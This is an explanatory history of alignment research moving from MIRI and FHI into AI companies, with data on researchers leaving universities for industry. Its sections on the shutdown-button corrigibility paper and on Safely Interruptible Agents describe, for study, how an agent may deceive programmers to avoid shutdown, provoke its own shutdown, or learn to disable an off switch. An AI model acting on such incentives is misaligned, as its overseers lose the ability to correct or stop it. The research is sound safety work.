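# How AI alignment research moved from independent institutes into AI companies

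## Alignment research before 2014: MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute

Alignment research is technical work on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, including systems more capable than people. It is part of AI safety research, which also covers robustness, preventing misuse and testing for dangerous abilities. Capabilities research is work that mainly makes AI systems more capable. In 2014 only a handful of people did alignment research full time, most of them at two small organisations, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. By 2023 DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all had large safety teams, FHI was close to shutting down and MIRI was giving up technical research.

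In this report, an independent institute is a non-profit or university centre that studies AI risk and does not build or sell leading AI systems. An AI company is one that develops the most capable systems, chiefly DeepMind (owned by Google), OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI counts as a company from its founding in 2015, although it began as a non-profit.

The companies' share of alignment research can rise in three ways: a researcher leaves an institute for a company, a company hires someone new to the field, or an institute shrinks or closes. Only the first involves a researcher moving from one to the other. If institutes employ eight alignment researchers and companies employ two, the companies' share is 20%. One researcher moving to a company would raise it to 30%, one new hire would raise it to 27%, and the loss of one institute post would raise it to 22%.

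### MIRI from 2000 to its technical agenda

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Its stated mission, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders at first meant to build such a system themselves. They began developing a programming language for AI work but cancelled it in 2003. In 2005 the organisation moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, and the investor Peter Thiel began to support it.

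Until 2004 Yudkowsky was the whole research staff. The organisation then grew, but most of the growth went into outreach: a yearly conference called the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky's long series of essays on rational thinking. In MIRI's *2013 in Review*, Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director at the time, put the public research output of the first twelve years at a few non-technical works, some philosophical writing on decision theory and three "somewhat technical" papers. (Muehlhauser thought Yudkowsky had done a good deal more that nobody had written up.)

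In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published objections to the institute, including doubts about its organisational competence. Muehlhauser read a draft and largely accepted the criticism. He replied that the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or mistaken for reasons the institute had never clearly explained in writing. Early in 2013 the institute renamed itself MIRI and turned to mathematics. That year 35 researchers, almost all under thirty, attended its five research workshops. Fifteen had doctorates, including nine in mathematics and four in computer science. Three of the 35 held university posts at assistant professor level or above.

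The workshops served partly to recruit researchers. At the end of 2013, Yudkowsky was the only researcher among MIRI's five full-time employees. In March 2014, MIRI (2014) announced that it had hired two workshop participants, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares. Soares, one of the field's early recruits, was still working at Google when he first attended a workshop, according to the introductory post in *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI executive director Nate Soares*.

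Individual donors paid for nearly all of this. According to the fundraising part of MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), in the twelve months from March 2013 Jed McCaleb gave cryptocurrency worth $525,000, Thiel gave $250,000 and Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, gave $100,000. These gifts made up a little over half of the year's total of roughly $1.66 million. MIRI received no foundation grants in that period. When it asked its larger donors how they had first heard of it, 21 of about 35 named Yudkowsky's blog posts. MIRI spent $702,093 in 2013 and $947,787 in 2014, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

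MIRI had three full-time researchers when it wrote down what it thought the field should work on. It released the result on 23 December 2014 in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) used "aligned" for a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. This is narrower than the present meaning because it excludes every system that existed then or is in ordinary use now. The paper listed six research topics.

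Four of the six concern how to specify an agent that reasons well at all. "Realistic world models" is the problem of how a program should learn about a world that contains the program itself, since the standard theory places the learner outside that world. Decision theory concerns what it means for a fixed program to consider an action it will not take. Their example is a program that plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Under standard causal reasoning it should betray the copy, although the copy is bound to make the same choice and both would do better by cooperating. "Logical uncertainty" is the problem of reasoning well without time to work out every consequence of what one knows. "Vingean reflection", named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is the problem of how a program could trust a more intelligent successor whose actions it cannot predict. Gödel's second incompleteness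 theorem is an obstacle here, because a sufficiently powerful formal system cannot prove its own consistency, and so cannot prove that a successor using the same rules will reason consistently.

The fifth topic is tolerance of human error, and the sixth is value learning. A program that learns what people want from labelled examples could easily learn the wrong thing. Soares and Fallenstein imagined one that was trained on examples of happy humans marked "good" and went on to build smiling mechanical dolls. A later version of the document was titled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and "agent foundations" became the usual name for MIRI's mathematical research on how to make an ideal reasoning agent reliable.

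### A worked example: the shutdown button

Error tolerance is the easiest of these topics to follow without a background in logic. Its central term is "corrigible", which describes a system that cooperates when its makers try to correct it. MIRI researchers and Stuart Armstrong of FHI wrote *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which studies a very small case, a button that turns the agent off. MIRI announced the paper in October 2014 (*New paper*, 2014), and it appeared at an AI conference workshop in January 2015.

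In decision theory, an agent is a procedure that picks the action with the highest expected score, and a utility function assigns the scores. If the score is a factory's output, a factory that runs tomorrow scores higher than one that stands idle. Actions that disable a shutdown button therefore tend to have higher expected scores than actions that leave it alone, even if nobody gave the agent a wish to survive.

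In the paper's model the agent acts once, the programmers then press the button or do not, and the agent acts a second time. There are two utility functions to start from. One describes the normal goal, which the programmers may have got wrong, and the other rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single function that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
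2. It has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. It has no incentive to cause a press.
4. It builds other agents, or successors to itself, only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. In all other respects it pursues the normal goal.

The obvious first approach is to score the agent normally while the shutdown button is unpressed and give it a fixed score for shutting down once somebody presses it. The agent's incentives then depend on the size of that fixed score, as an invented example shows. Suppose normal operation scores 100 points, the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button, and the agent can give up 1 point of output to deceive them and lower that chance to 10%. If shutting down scores 0, the agent's expected score is 50 if it is honest and about 89 if it deceives them. If shutting down scores 200, the agent instead benefits from making a press more likely. Its expected score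 is 150 if it leaves the chance at 50% and about 190 if it gives up 1 point to raise the chance to 90%. Soares and colleagues pointed out that an agent with this second incentive might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would press the button. If shutting down scores exactly 100, either manipulation would slightly lower the agent's expected score.

But a payment that is right today will be wrong tomorrow. An agent that wins a lottery suddenly has more to lose from being switched off. Armstrong's answer, which goes back to an FHI technical report of 2010, was "utility indifference": recompute the payment for every action the agent might take. In the 2015 version, the agent that has taken action $a$ and then sees the button pressed receives its shutdown score plus a correction

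$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{not pressed};\, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{pressed};\, a]$$

where $U_N$ is the normal score, $U_S$ is the shutdown score and $E$ stands for the expected value. The first term pays the agent what it could have expected had nobody pressed. The second takes away what it expects to earn by shutting down. Put together, the expected total is the same whether or not anyone presses, so there is no longer any reason to spend output on changing the odds. The agent also still shuts down when told to, because the correction is already settled by the time it picks its last action and cannot affect that choice.

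The expected total for each action now equals the expected normal score *given that nobody presses the button*. The agent therefore plans exactly as if a press could never happen, and Soares and colleagues showed that this causes two failures.

For example, the agent might run a building site and write the software for its heavy machines. Making the machines halt on a shutdown signal would take extra programming. An agent that plans as though the button will stay unpressed gains nothing from that work, so it will skip it however dangerous the runaway machines would be, and requirement 4 will not be met.

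In an example of the other failure, an agent gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected score is 5. It can instead build a mechanical arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected score given no press is 10, and the correction gives the agent the same 10 when the arm presses the button. The agent therefore gets 10 however the fair coin lands, but it does so by causing its own shutdown on tails, which violates requirement 3. By the same reasoning, it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button on heads, which violates requirement 2.

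Soares and colleagues thought the coin problem might be solved by a better way of reasoning about what would have happened in other circumstances. They were less hopeful about the building-site problem, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also doubted that penalizing the agent for deception would work, since an agent with a reason to deceive would look for methods that the definition of "deception" had missed. It was also unclear whether shutting down should mean that a machine halfway through a building stops at once or keeps working for days to make the site safe. They concluded that no solution yet existed. The problem has remained open for more than a decade since, and a January 2026 workshop paper (Nayebi, 2026) took the same five requirements as its starting point.

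The researchers wanted a toy case small enough to reason about exactly, and did not expect anyone to install such a button by these methods. They produced clear proofs and a mostly negative result. The agenda's funders later asked how far lessons about an ideal score-maximiser carry over to the systems engineers actually build, which is a fair question about the whole agenda.

### The Future of Humanity Institute

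FHI came to alignment research from philosophy. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, founded it in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur. Martin gave the university more than £70 million (Ough, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*), and a small part of it paid for a few people for three years. Anders Sandberg, one of the first hires, later wrote in his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years.

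Those researchers spent little of their time on AI. The first big project was a study, funded by the European Union, of the ethics of human enhancement, and Sandberg admits that staff sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The Oxford Martin School, which Martin's gift created, supplied £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, or under £200,000 a year, and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014. From 2005 to 2016, the school provided 60% of FHI's funding. Private donors gave 20%, and the remaining 20% came from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted research on risk in the insurance business.

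FHI turned to AI partly because a book Bostrom was writing changed subject. He began it in 2009 as a book on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its long-term potential, but the chapter on AI grew until it became the whole book. FHI held its first conference on AI in January 2011. Demis Hassabis spoke there for the newly founded DeepMind, and an early manuscript of Bostrom's book circulated among the guests. FHI then took on Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

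The two institutes drew on the same small circle of people. Armstrong had attended MIRI's decision theory workshop in 2010, Dewey had been a MIRI research associate, and FHI hosted a MIRI workshop in Oxford in November 2013. In the spring of 2014 the institutes had about five salaried technical posts between them, counting Armstrong, Dewey and MIRI's three researchers. This total leaves out part-time staff and associates such as Paul Christiano, whose ideas had already shaped one of the workshop results.

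Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would have reason to gather resources and resist interference, almost regardless of its goal, so its makers might not get a second attempt. The book became a bestseller. Ough reports that Bill Gates and Elon Musk praised it, and that Sam Altman, who had just taken charge of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it the best thing he had seen on the subject. FHI's income rose substantially afterwards, and the institute grew to about 40 staff before a hiring freeze in 2020 and closure in 2024.

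### Why the work sat outside departments and companies

Part of the explanation is that the research needed almost no equipment. Work on the shutdown problem took some probability theory and a few pages of algebra, and the other topics on MIRI's list were similar. Soares and Fallenstein argued that although nobody could test designs for smarter-than-human systems, because none existed, researchers could still try to state exactly what such a system was supposed to do. They compared this to computer chess. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player in terms of search trees. No computer can search the full tree, but it would be hard to trust a practical shortcut without first knowing what it was meant to approximate. They argued that theory had to come first where mistakes could be catastrophic.

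They also chose topics that other people were neglecting. They called program verification, the mathematical checking of software, "absolutely crucial" for reliable programs, but left it out mainly because an active community was already working on it. Their distance from computer science departments was therefore partly deliberate.

The institutes also had a reputation problem. Sandberg recalls that AI practitioners doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that many of FHI's topics were derided. Sandberg also recalls that academic funders preferred subjects with prestige, a track record and a clear home in one discipline, all of which FHI lacked at its start. This is an insider's account, and members of the institutes had reason to remember themselves as misunderstood pioneers. Muehlhauser's review, written at the time, is less flattering to MIRI. Leading researchers most often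 complained to Muehlhauser that the work was not formal enough, or was too unclear to be worth the effort of reading. Muehlhauser had also found earlier academic work related to every open problem Yudkowsky had described, and concluded that much of the programme could fit inside ordinary university research if MIRI presented it differently.

Not all computer scientists were hostile to the subject. Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni had called for work on safe autonomous programs as early as 1994, and Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, gave the keynote address at an FHI conference in Oxford in September 2013. It seems more likely that the subject looked like a risky career choice for young academics who needed to publish papers, while an institute could offer a salary without teaching duties and, at MIRI, without grant applications to write.

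Companies played little part in alignment research at this time. Of the three that would later employ many alignment researchers, only DeepMind existed in 2014, and a mathematician working on the six topics had little need for its computers or engineers.

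## How machine learning research moved into companies

While MIRI and FHI worked with little more than pen and paper, machine learning researchers were leaving universities for companies. Machine learning is the branch of AI in which programs learn from examples instead of following handwritten rules. Research in this field began moving into companies before alignment research did. The move also involved far more people, and there is much better data on it.

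### The hires of 2013 to 2015

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto and two graduate students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won the ImageNet challenge, a contest in labelling photographs, by a large margin. Their program, AlexNet, used deep learning, which trains many-layered networks on very large sets of examples. After the win, Hinton sold a start-up from his laboratory to Google in 2013, and all three went to work there. Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) dates the wider reorganisation of AI research from that sale.

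At the end of 2013 Yann LeCun stepped back from full-time work at New York University to become the first director of Facebook's AI laboratory. In 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, Andrew Ng of Stanford became chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu. Early in 2015 Uber hired about 40 researchers and engineers from Carnegie Mellon University's robotics centre to work on self-driving cars.

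### Counts of people, papers and models

The most widely quoted figures on the move into companies come from a short article by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, published in *Science* in March 2023. Eastwood summarised it for MIT's business school in *Study*. Ahmed and colleagues compared several measures of AI research's inputs and outputs over time.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
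| New North American AI PhDs who went into industry | 21% (2004) | almost 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading AI conferences with at least one company author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| Companies' share of the ten largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Share of the time that companies, alone or with universities, held the best result on standard tests | 62% (before 2017) | 91% (since 2020) |

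The last two rows need careful reading. Ahmed and colleagues measured a model's size by its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and averaged the shares over three years. The 96% describes the most expensive part of the field, because building the largest model of the year depends mostly on money. It leaves out a university group that invents a better method and tries it on a small network. The share of papers is a better guide to research as a whole, and it is far lower, even though a paper with ten authors counts if just one of them works at a company.

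Ahmed and colleagues also found that companies' hiring of AI professors had risen eightfold since 2006, while the total number of computer science research faculty grew far more slowly. The eightfold rise could have started from a small number. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin counted 221 professors at North American universities who took industry jobs between 2004 and 2018, or about 15 a year, according to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020). They collected the cases by hand from LinkedIn and supplemented them with affiliations printed on papers, according to the AI Index (2021), so they probably missed some people who had no LinkedIn profile and stopped publishing.

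Even so few departures seem to have affected AI start-ups. Gofman and Jin found that after universities lost professors, their graduates founded fewer AI start-ups, and those start-ups raised less early funding. The effect was largest for founders with PhDs, perhaps because the professors who left would have trained the next group of specialists.

### Where the 70% comes from

The PhD figure comes from the Taulbee Survey, which the Computing Research Association sends every year to North American departments that award doctorates in computing. The departments fill it in rather than the graduates themselves. For the association's *2020 Taulbee Survey* (2021), 179 of 279 departments (64%) replied. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics on AI, gives the small head counts behind the percentages. The 70% for 2020 represents 153 of 219 people.

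| Year | Industry | Academia | All three sectors, with government | Industry share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 154 | 49% |
| 2012 | 101 | 47 | 154 | 66% |
| 2014 | 85 | 43 | 136 | 63% |
| 2016 | 134 | 63 | 201 | 67% |
| 2018 | 162 | 73 | 238 | 68% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 362 | 77% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 442 | 65% |

If the 21% figure for 2004 is based on the same definitions, more than half of the rise to 70% in the share of new PhDs joining companies had happened by 2010. That was two years before AlexNet and three before Hinton joined Google. From 2012 to 2020 the share rose by four points, with a dip to 56% in 2013. Deep learning is therefore very unlikely to have drawn new PhDs into companies in the 2000s. The growth after 2015 was in the number of people involved.

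Non-response could distort these figures in several ways. Departments that don't reply take their graduates out of the count. Suppose the 219 graduates of 2020 were 64% of the true total, which would leave about 123 missing. If half of the missing went into industry, the true share was 63%, and if nine in ten did, it was 77%. Even if none did, it was 45%, still more than twice the 2004 figure. So non-response makes the 70% uncertain by several points, but it would struggle to produce the whole rise. (The 2004 figure has the same weakness. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada* puts response rates since 2004 between 61% and 83%.)

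Departments that do reply often don't know where their graduates went. In the Computing Research Association's latest survey, which covers all computing PhDs, US departments could not name a type of employer for 578 of 2,093 new graduates in 2025. Of the others, 62% had gone into industry. The industry share of all 2,093 could be anywhere from 45% to 72%, depending on what the 578 are doing. The federal survey of new doctorates asks the graduates themselves. Its response rate has been above 90% since 1957, compared with an average of 73% among US institutions for Taulbee, according to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

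Changes in who responds to a survey can also create a false trend. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* warns of this in its own data, because large research departments may reply more consistently than others. The overall response rate fell from 64% in 2020 to 50% in 2024. It rose to 62% in 2025 only because the association invited 226 units instead of 314, and the number of replies fell from 157 to 141.

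Industry's share of new AI PhDs fell from 77% in 2022 to 65% in 2024. Stanford HAI says this challenges the idea of a brain drain, since companies hired about as many new AI PhDs in 2024 as in 2022, while the number who stayed in academia nearly doubled. The Computing Research Association now also tracks a fixed group of 63 academic units that replied every year, which removes the effect of changing respondents. In that group, industry's share of all new computing PhDs with known jobs fell from 63% in 2022 to 55% in 2024, then rose to 61% in 2025. This suggests that the fall was probably real and may already be over, though the trend for AI alone could differ.

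Professors, too, disagree about how this affects universities. In Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025), some feared for AI departments and the training of the next PhD students, while others saw universities as a thriving part of a booming market.

### Employment records

The Taulbee figures count people who take jobs in a given period. The best source for the number working in each place at one date is Akcigit and colleagues, who matched published researchers to the US Census Bureau's employment records. They were able to follow the jobs and pay of 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including people who had stopped publishing, whom earlier studies tended to lose track of. They count someone as an AI researcher if the field that person has published in most is AI or a neighbouring topic.

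The share of these researchers working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Industry's share of AI papers rose much less, from 27% to 32%. The share of academics leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s. At 3.4% a year, 29% of academics would leave within ten years if nobody came back, and Akcigit and colleagues found that about 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later. Young researchers left most often, and the yearly rate among those under 40 reached 6.6% in 2021.

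These numbers use broad definitions of "industry" and "academics". "Industry" covers everything outside colleges, universities and a few kinds of training school, so it includes hospitals, and a researcher at MIRI would have counted as industry too. "Academics" include doctoral students on a university payroll who have published a paper, so some of those who left academia were new graduates taking a first job. The matching also failed for 37% of author-paper pairs, although that rate stayed stable over time.

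### Computing power, data and pay

People usually give three reasons for the move: companies had more computing power, more data and more money for salaries.

Companies have much more computing power than universities. Ahmed and colleagues found that in 2021 companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times the size of universities'. Google's parent company spent $1.5 billion on DeepMind in 2019, as much as all US government agencies outside defence allocated to AI in 2021. At Canada's national computing service for academics, demand for graphics chips, the usual hardware for deep learning, grew 25-fold from 2013, and the service could meet only about a fifth of that demand.

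The gap has not closed since. Stanford HAI counted 95 notable AI models released in 2025, using a list that the research group Epoch AI compiles by hand. Companies built 87 of them, universities built one, and the two built five together. In Eastwood's article, Thompson attributes the gap to the difficulty of dividing AI research the way drug research is divided. A university can find a new drug target at a reasonable cost and leave the clinical trials to a company, but a new version of ChatGPT has to build on the whole existing model, which OpenAI owns.

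I would expect a shortage of computing power to matter most to people who train large models, and few people did that before 2012.

 Computing power therefore explains the 2010s better than the earlier rise in the share of PhDs going into industry.

The evidence that data drew researchers into companies is weaker. Companies collect data as a by-product of their business, and in 2020 WhatsApp users alone sent roughly 100 billion messages a day. But nobody seems to have measured how much this attracted researchers, and the result that set off the hiring is evidence against it, since a university team achieved it in 2012 using ImageNet, which was open to the whole research community.

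Pay is the best-documented part of this shift. Akcigit and colleagues estimated that the top 1% of AI researchers in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, in 2015 dollars. The top 1% in universities earned $301,000 and $392,000, so the gap grew about fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million a year. The true gap is probably larger, since the records leave out stock options that employees have not yet exercised. Average academic pay in AI fell by 22% after inflation, but partly because the field took on more doctoral students and part-time teachers. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, which published the paper, adds that universities fund research partly from teaching income and grants, which leaves them little room to match industry pay.

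Researchers who left for industry ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. For scientists in general, the difference was 23%. The Guardian's *Big tech firms’ AI hiring frenzy leads to brain drain* reported that company salaries in Britain were two to five times as high as university ones. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reported that Meta offered much larger packages in 2025, worth up to $300 million over four years, but mainly to people who already worked at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies.

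None of this separates the three causes, because a researcher who joined Google got all three at once. Akcigit and colleagues rely on timing to tell them apart. Top pay began rising sharply around the time of AlexNet. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. After that, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for large, long-established firms rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the rate for all other firms stayed flat. That would be consistent with computing power deciding where people went. But a firm counted as long-established once it was 20 years old, and Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018, so some of the increase may just be Google changing category.

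### What researchers published after they moved

Companies recruited researchers for their published work, and those researchers published less after they moved. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) followed 150,000 computer science researchers and compared those whose papers were accepted at a leading AI conference with similar researchers whose papers were rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to a top technology firm within one to three years by 2 to 6 percentage points. Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that because researchers publish less after such moves, about 1,000 fewer AI papers are published each year, and 2,000 fewer in the rest of computer science.

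Akcigit and colleagues measured the same decline by comparing academics who went to industry with academics who went to another university, because people who change jobs differ from people who stay put. They matched the two groups by field, age and year, and tracked them from three years before the move to three years after. By the third year, those in industry were publishing about 65% fewer papers than expected from the comparison group, and were 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything at all. Their patents rose by 530%, from a low starting point. The two groups had been on similar paths before the move, which makes the comparison more believable. It can't rule out that people went to industry because they had already tired of writing papers, and it doesn't cover research that companies keep to themselves.

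It is harder to tell whether the papers company researchers still publish are worse. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki et al., 2025) used OpenAlex, an open database of publications, to follow researchers from universities into companies. Young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move, and their later work tended to be less novel and have less impact. However, the database covers only what companies let their staff publish, which may not be their most original work. Companies also hire people at a high point in their careers, so some decline would be likely wherever they went next.

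*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) covers 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, grouped by the funders they acknowledged. The median paper with company funding had 86 citations, against 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for papers that named no funder. This seems to contradict the earlier finding, but the study compared papers, not the same researchers before and after a move. Both results can be true if companies pick researchers who are already highly cited.

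Some of their other findings are weaker than they look. They report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Each percentage is the group's h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each) divided by its number of papers. That ratio tends to fall as a group gets bigger, and the company-funded group was less than a fifth the size of the group with other funding. They also call company-funded research insular because it cites other company-funded work about 2 percentage points more than average, but by the same measure the other two groups showed a stronger preference for work from their own group. The preference they report for recent work is small, since the papers that company-funded research cited were 4.8 years old on average, against 5.0 for research without funding.

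Gnewuch and Ruas's count of company-funded papers is also a lower bound. The share peaked at 11% in 2020, far below the 38% that Ahmed and colleagues found by looking at authors' employers, since company staff writing on salary may have no funder to acknowledge. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. By 2022 the share had fallen to 9%, and Gnewuch and Ruas suspect that companies were turning from conferences to reports on their own websites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. Companies have also become more secretive about how they build their systems. Stanford HAI found that the developers of 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 did not release the training code, so outside researchers have little chance of reproducing the work.

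## 2014 to 2016: the first safety teams inside AI companies

DeepMind already had ties to both MIRI and FHI when Google bought it in 2014. Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis met in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher, and founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. Legg had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, according to *Shane Legg* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Hassabis spoke at FHI's 2011 conference. In an interview that year on the web forum LessWrong, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen close behind.

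DeepMind and MIRI also shared backers. Thiel put up £1.4 million of the £2 million that DeepMind first raised, according to *DeepMind and Google*, and Tallinn was another early investor. Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear of AI. At the 2009 Singularity Summit, he had said he worried less about a robot uprising than about the technology taking too long to arrive.

### Google's ethics board

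Fortune (2019) put the price at £400 million, or about $660 million at the 2014 exchange rate, while other reports gave $500 million or $600 million. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 26 January 2014) reported that Google had agreed to set up a board to oversee the use of the technology. Popular Science's *Google Buys AI Startup, Hires Ethics Board To Oversee It* described the board as a condition of the sale. Tallinn later said that the offer of a board was a strong reason for choosing Google over other buyers, but that he had not seen the details of the negotiations.

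Very little is known about what the board did. In an interview quoted by 9to5Google, Hassabis said he was setting up the board inside Google, and joked that DeepMind's programs were still only playing Atari games. In January 2017 the Guardian reported, in an article on the Oxford Martin School website, that the board had convened but its membership was still secret. Lucid.AI, a much smaller company in Texas, had published the names of the six members of its own board.

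Suleyman seems to have been uncomfortable with the secrecy too. According to Nature World News (2016), when he was asked what gave Google the right to pick the members without oversight, he answered that he had said the same thing to Larry Page, Google's co-founder. He also thought DeepMind's systems were decades away from the risks the board was meant to deal with. In December 2017 DeepMind (2017) named outside fellows, including Bostrom, but their role was to guide its published research on ethics. The original board's creation is good evidence that DeepMind's founders cared about the risks in 2014. But none of these reports describes a decision by the board, so they don't show that it changed anything at Google.

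### Puerto Rico and the 2015 grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit in Boston, did more to interest ordinary machine learning researchers in the subject. Its founders in 2014 included Tallinn, the MIT cosmologist Max Tegmark and Viktoriya Krakovna, a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard. In January 2015 it brought AI researchers together with people from FHI and other institutes at a conference in Puerto Rico. It also published an open letter calling for research on how to get the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) reports that the letter had 8,600 signatures by mid-2016.

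Later in 2015 FLI gave about $7 million to 37 projects. Most of the money came from a donation by Elon Musk. FHI researchers received $1.8 million, according to Sandberg, but part of this went to a new centre for AI strategy and policy, which did not do alignment research. Much of the rest went to university departments that had never worked with either institute. Carnegie Mellon, for example, received a grant for research on explaining the behaviour of complex AI systems.

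It is unclear how much this improved the subject's reputation. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimated that MIRI and FHI did almost all AI safety work in 2014, on $1.75 million between them, and that by 2016 more than 50 organisations had safety programmes and were spending about $6.6 million. Few of them would have started without the FLI grants, so the growth mostly shows that academics will work on a subject when somebody pays for it. The open letter is weaker evidence, since its wording was mild enough for a researcher who thought the danger remote to sign it. Nobody surveyed machine learning researchers before and after the conference. Puerto Rico clearly did not end the practitioners' doubts that Sandberg recalls, since FHI staff began publishing regularly at AI conferences partly to answer them.

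### OpenAI

Musk, Altman and a group of researchers that included Ilya Sutskever announced OpenAI, a non-profit with pledges of $1 billion, in December 2015. In its founding statement, OpenAI said it aimed to develop AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, free from any need to make money, and warned of the damage AI could do if people built or used it wrongly. Safety was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI, but the statement put at least as much weight on spreading the benefits widely, and it set out no programme of alignment research. Its main practical promise was that OpenAI's researchers would publish their papers and code.

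Four months later Bostrom finished a paper on how openness can conflict with safety, which the Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* lists among the year's work on AI strategy. He argued that sharing research makes it harder for any one developer to dominate, but can also narrow the gap between competitors. A developer with rivals close behind has more reason to skimp on precautions. OpenAI's safety research began in earnest only in 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

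### Safely Interruptible Agents

Two papers from June 2016 show what alignment research looked like when company researchers took part in it. Laurent Orseau of DeepMind wrote the first, *Safely Interruptible Agents*, with Stuart Armstrong of FHI, who had worked on MIRI's shutdown button paper. The earlier paper was about an agent that plans, while *Safely Interruptible Agents* is about one that learns by trial and error (reinforcement learning). Such an agent tries actions, receives rewards and gradually comes to prefer the actions that earn the most.

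"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, so it ought to go out. But half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it back inside, so it earns nothing. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of the job, a trip outside is worth only 0.5 on average, and it will stay indoors. It learns the wrong behaviour even though its designers chose the right rewards. An agent could learn to disable its own off switch in the same way.

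Orseau and Armstrong treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, the rule by which it picks actions:

$$\text{INT}_\theta(\pi) = \theta I\,\pi^{\text{INT}} + (1-\theta I)\,\pi$$

$\pi$ is the agent's own policy, and $\pi^{\text{INT}}$ is the policy people impose on it, such as "stop moving". $I$ depends on the situation and equals 1 when a signal to interrupt has arrived. $\theta$ is the probability that the agent obeys the signal. An agent is safely interruptible if, even as $\theta$ rises towards 1, its own policy still approaches the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. $\theta$ has to start below 1 because an agent that always stops at the same spot never finds out what lies beyond it.

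Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$, the future reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After every step they move one entry a little way towards a target:

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

In both, $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in the new state, while Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes next. During an interruption, somebody else has chosen that action.

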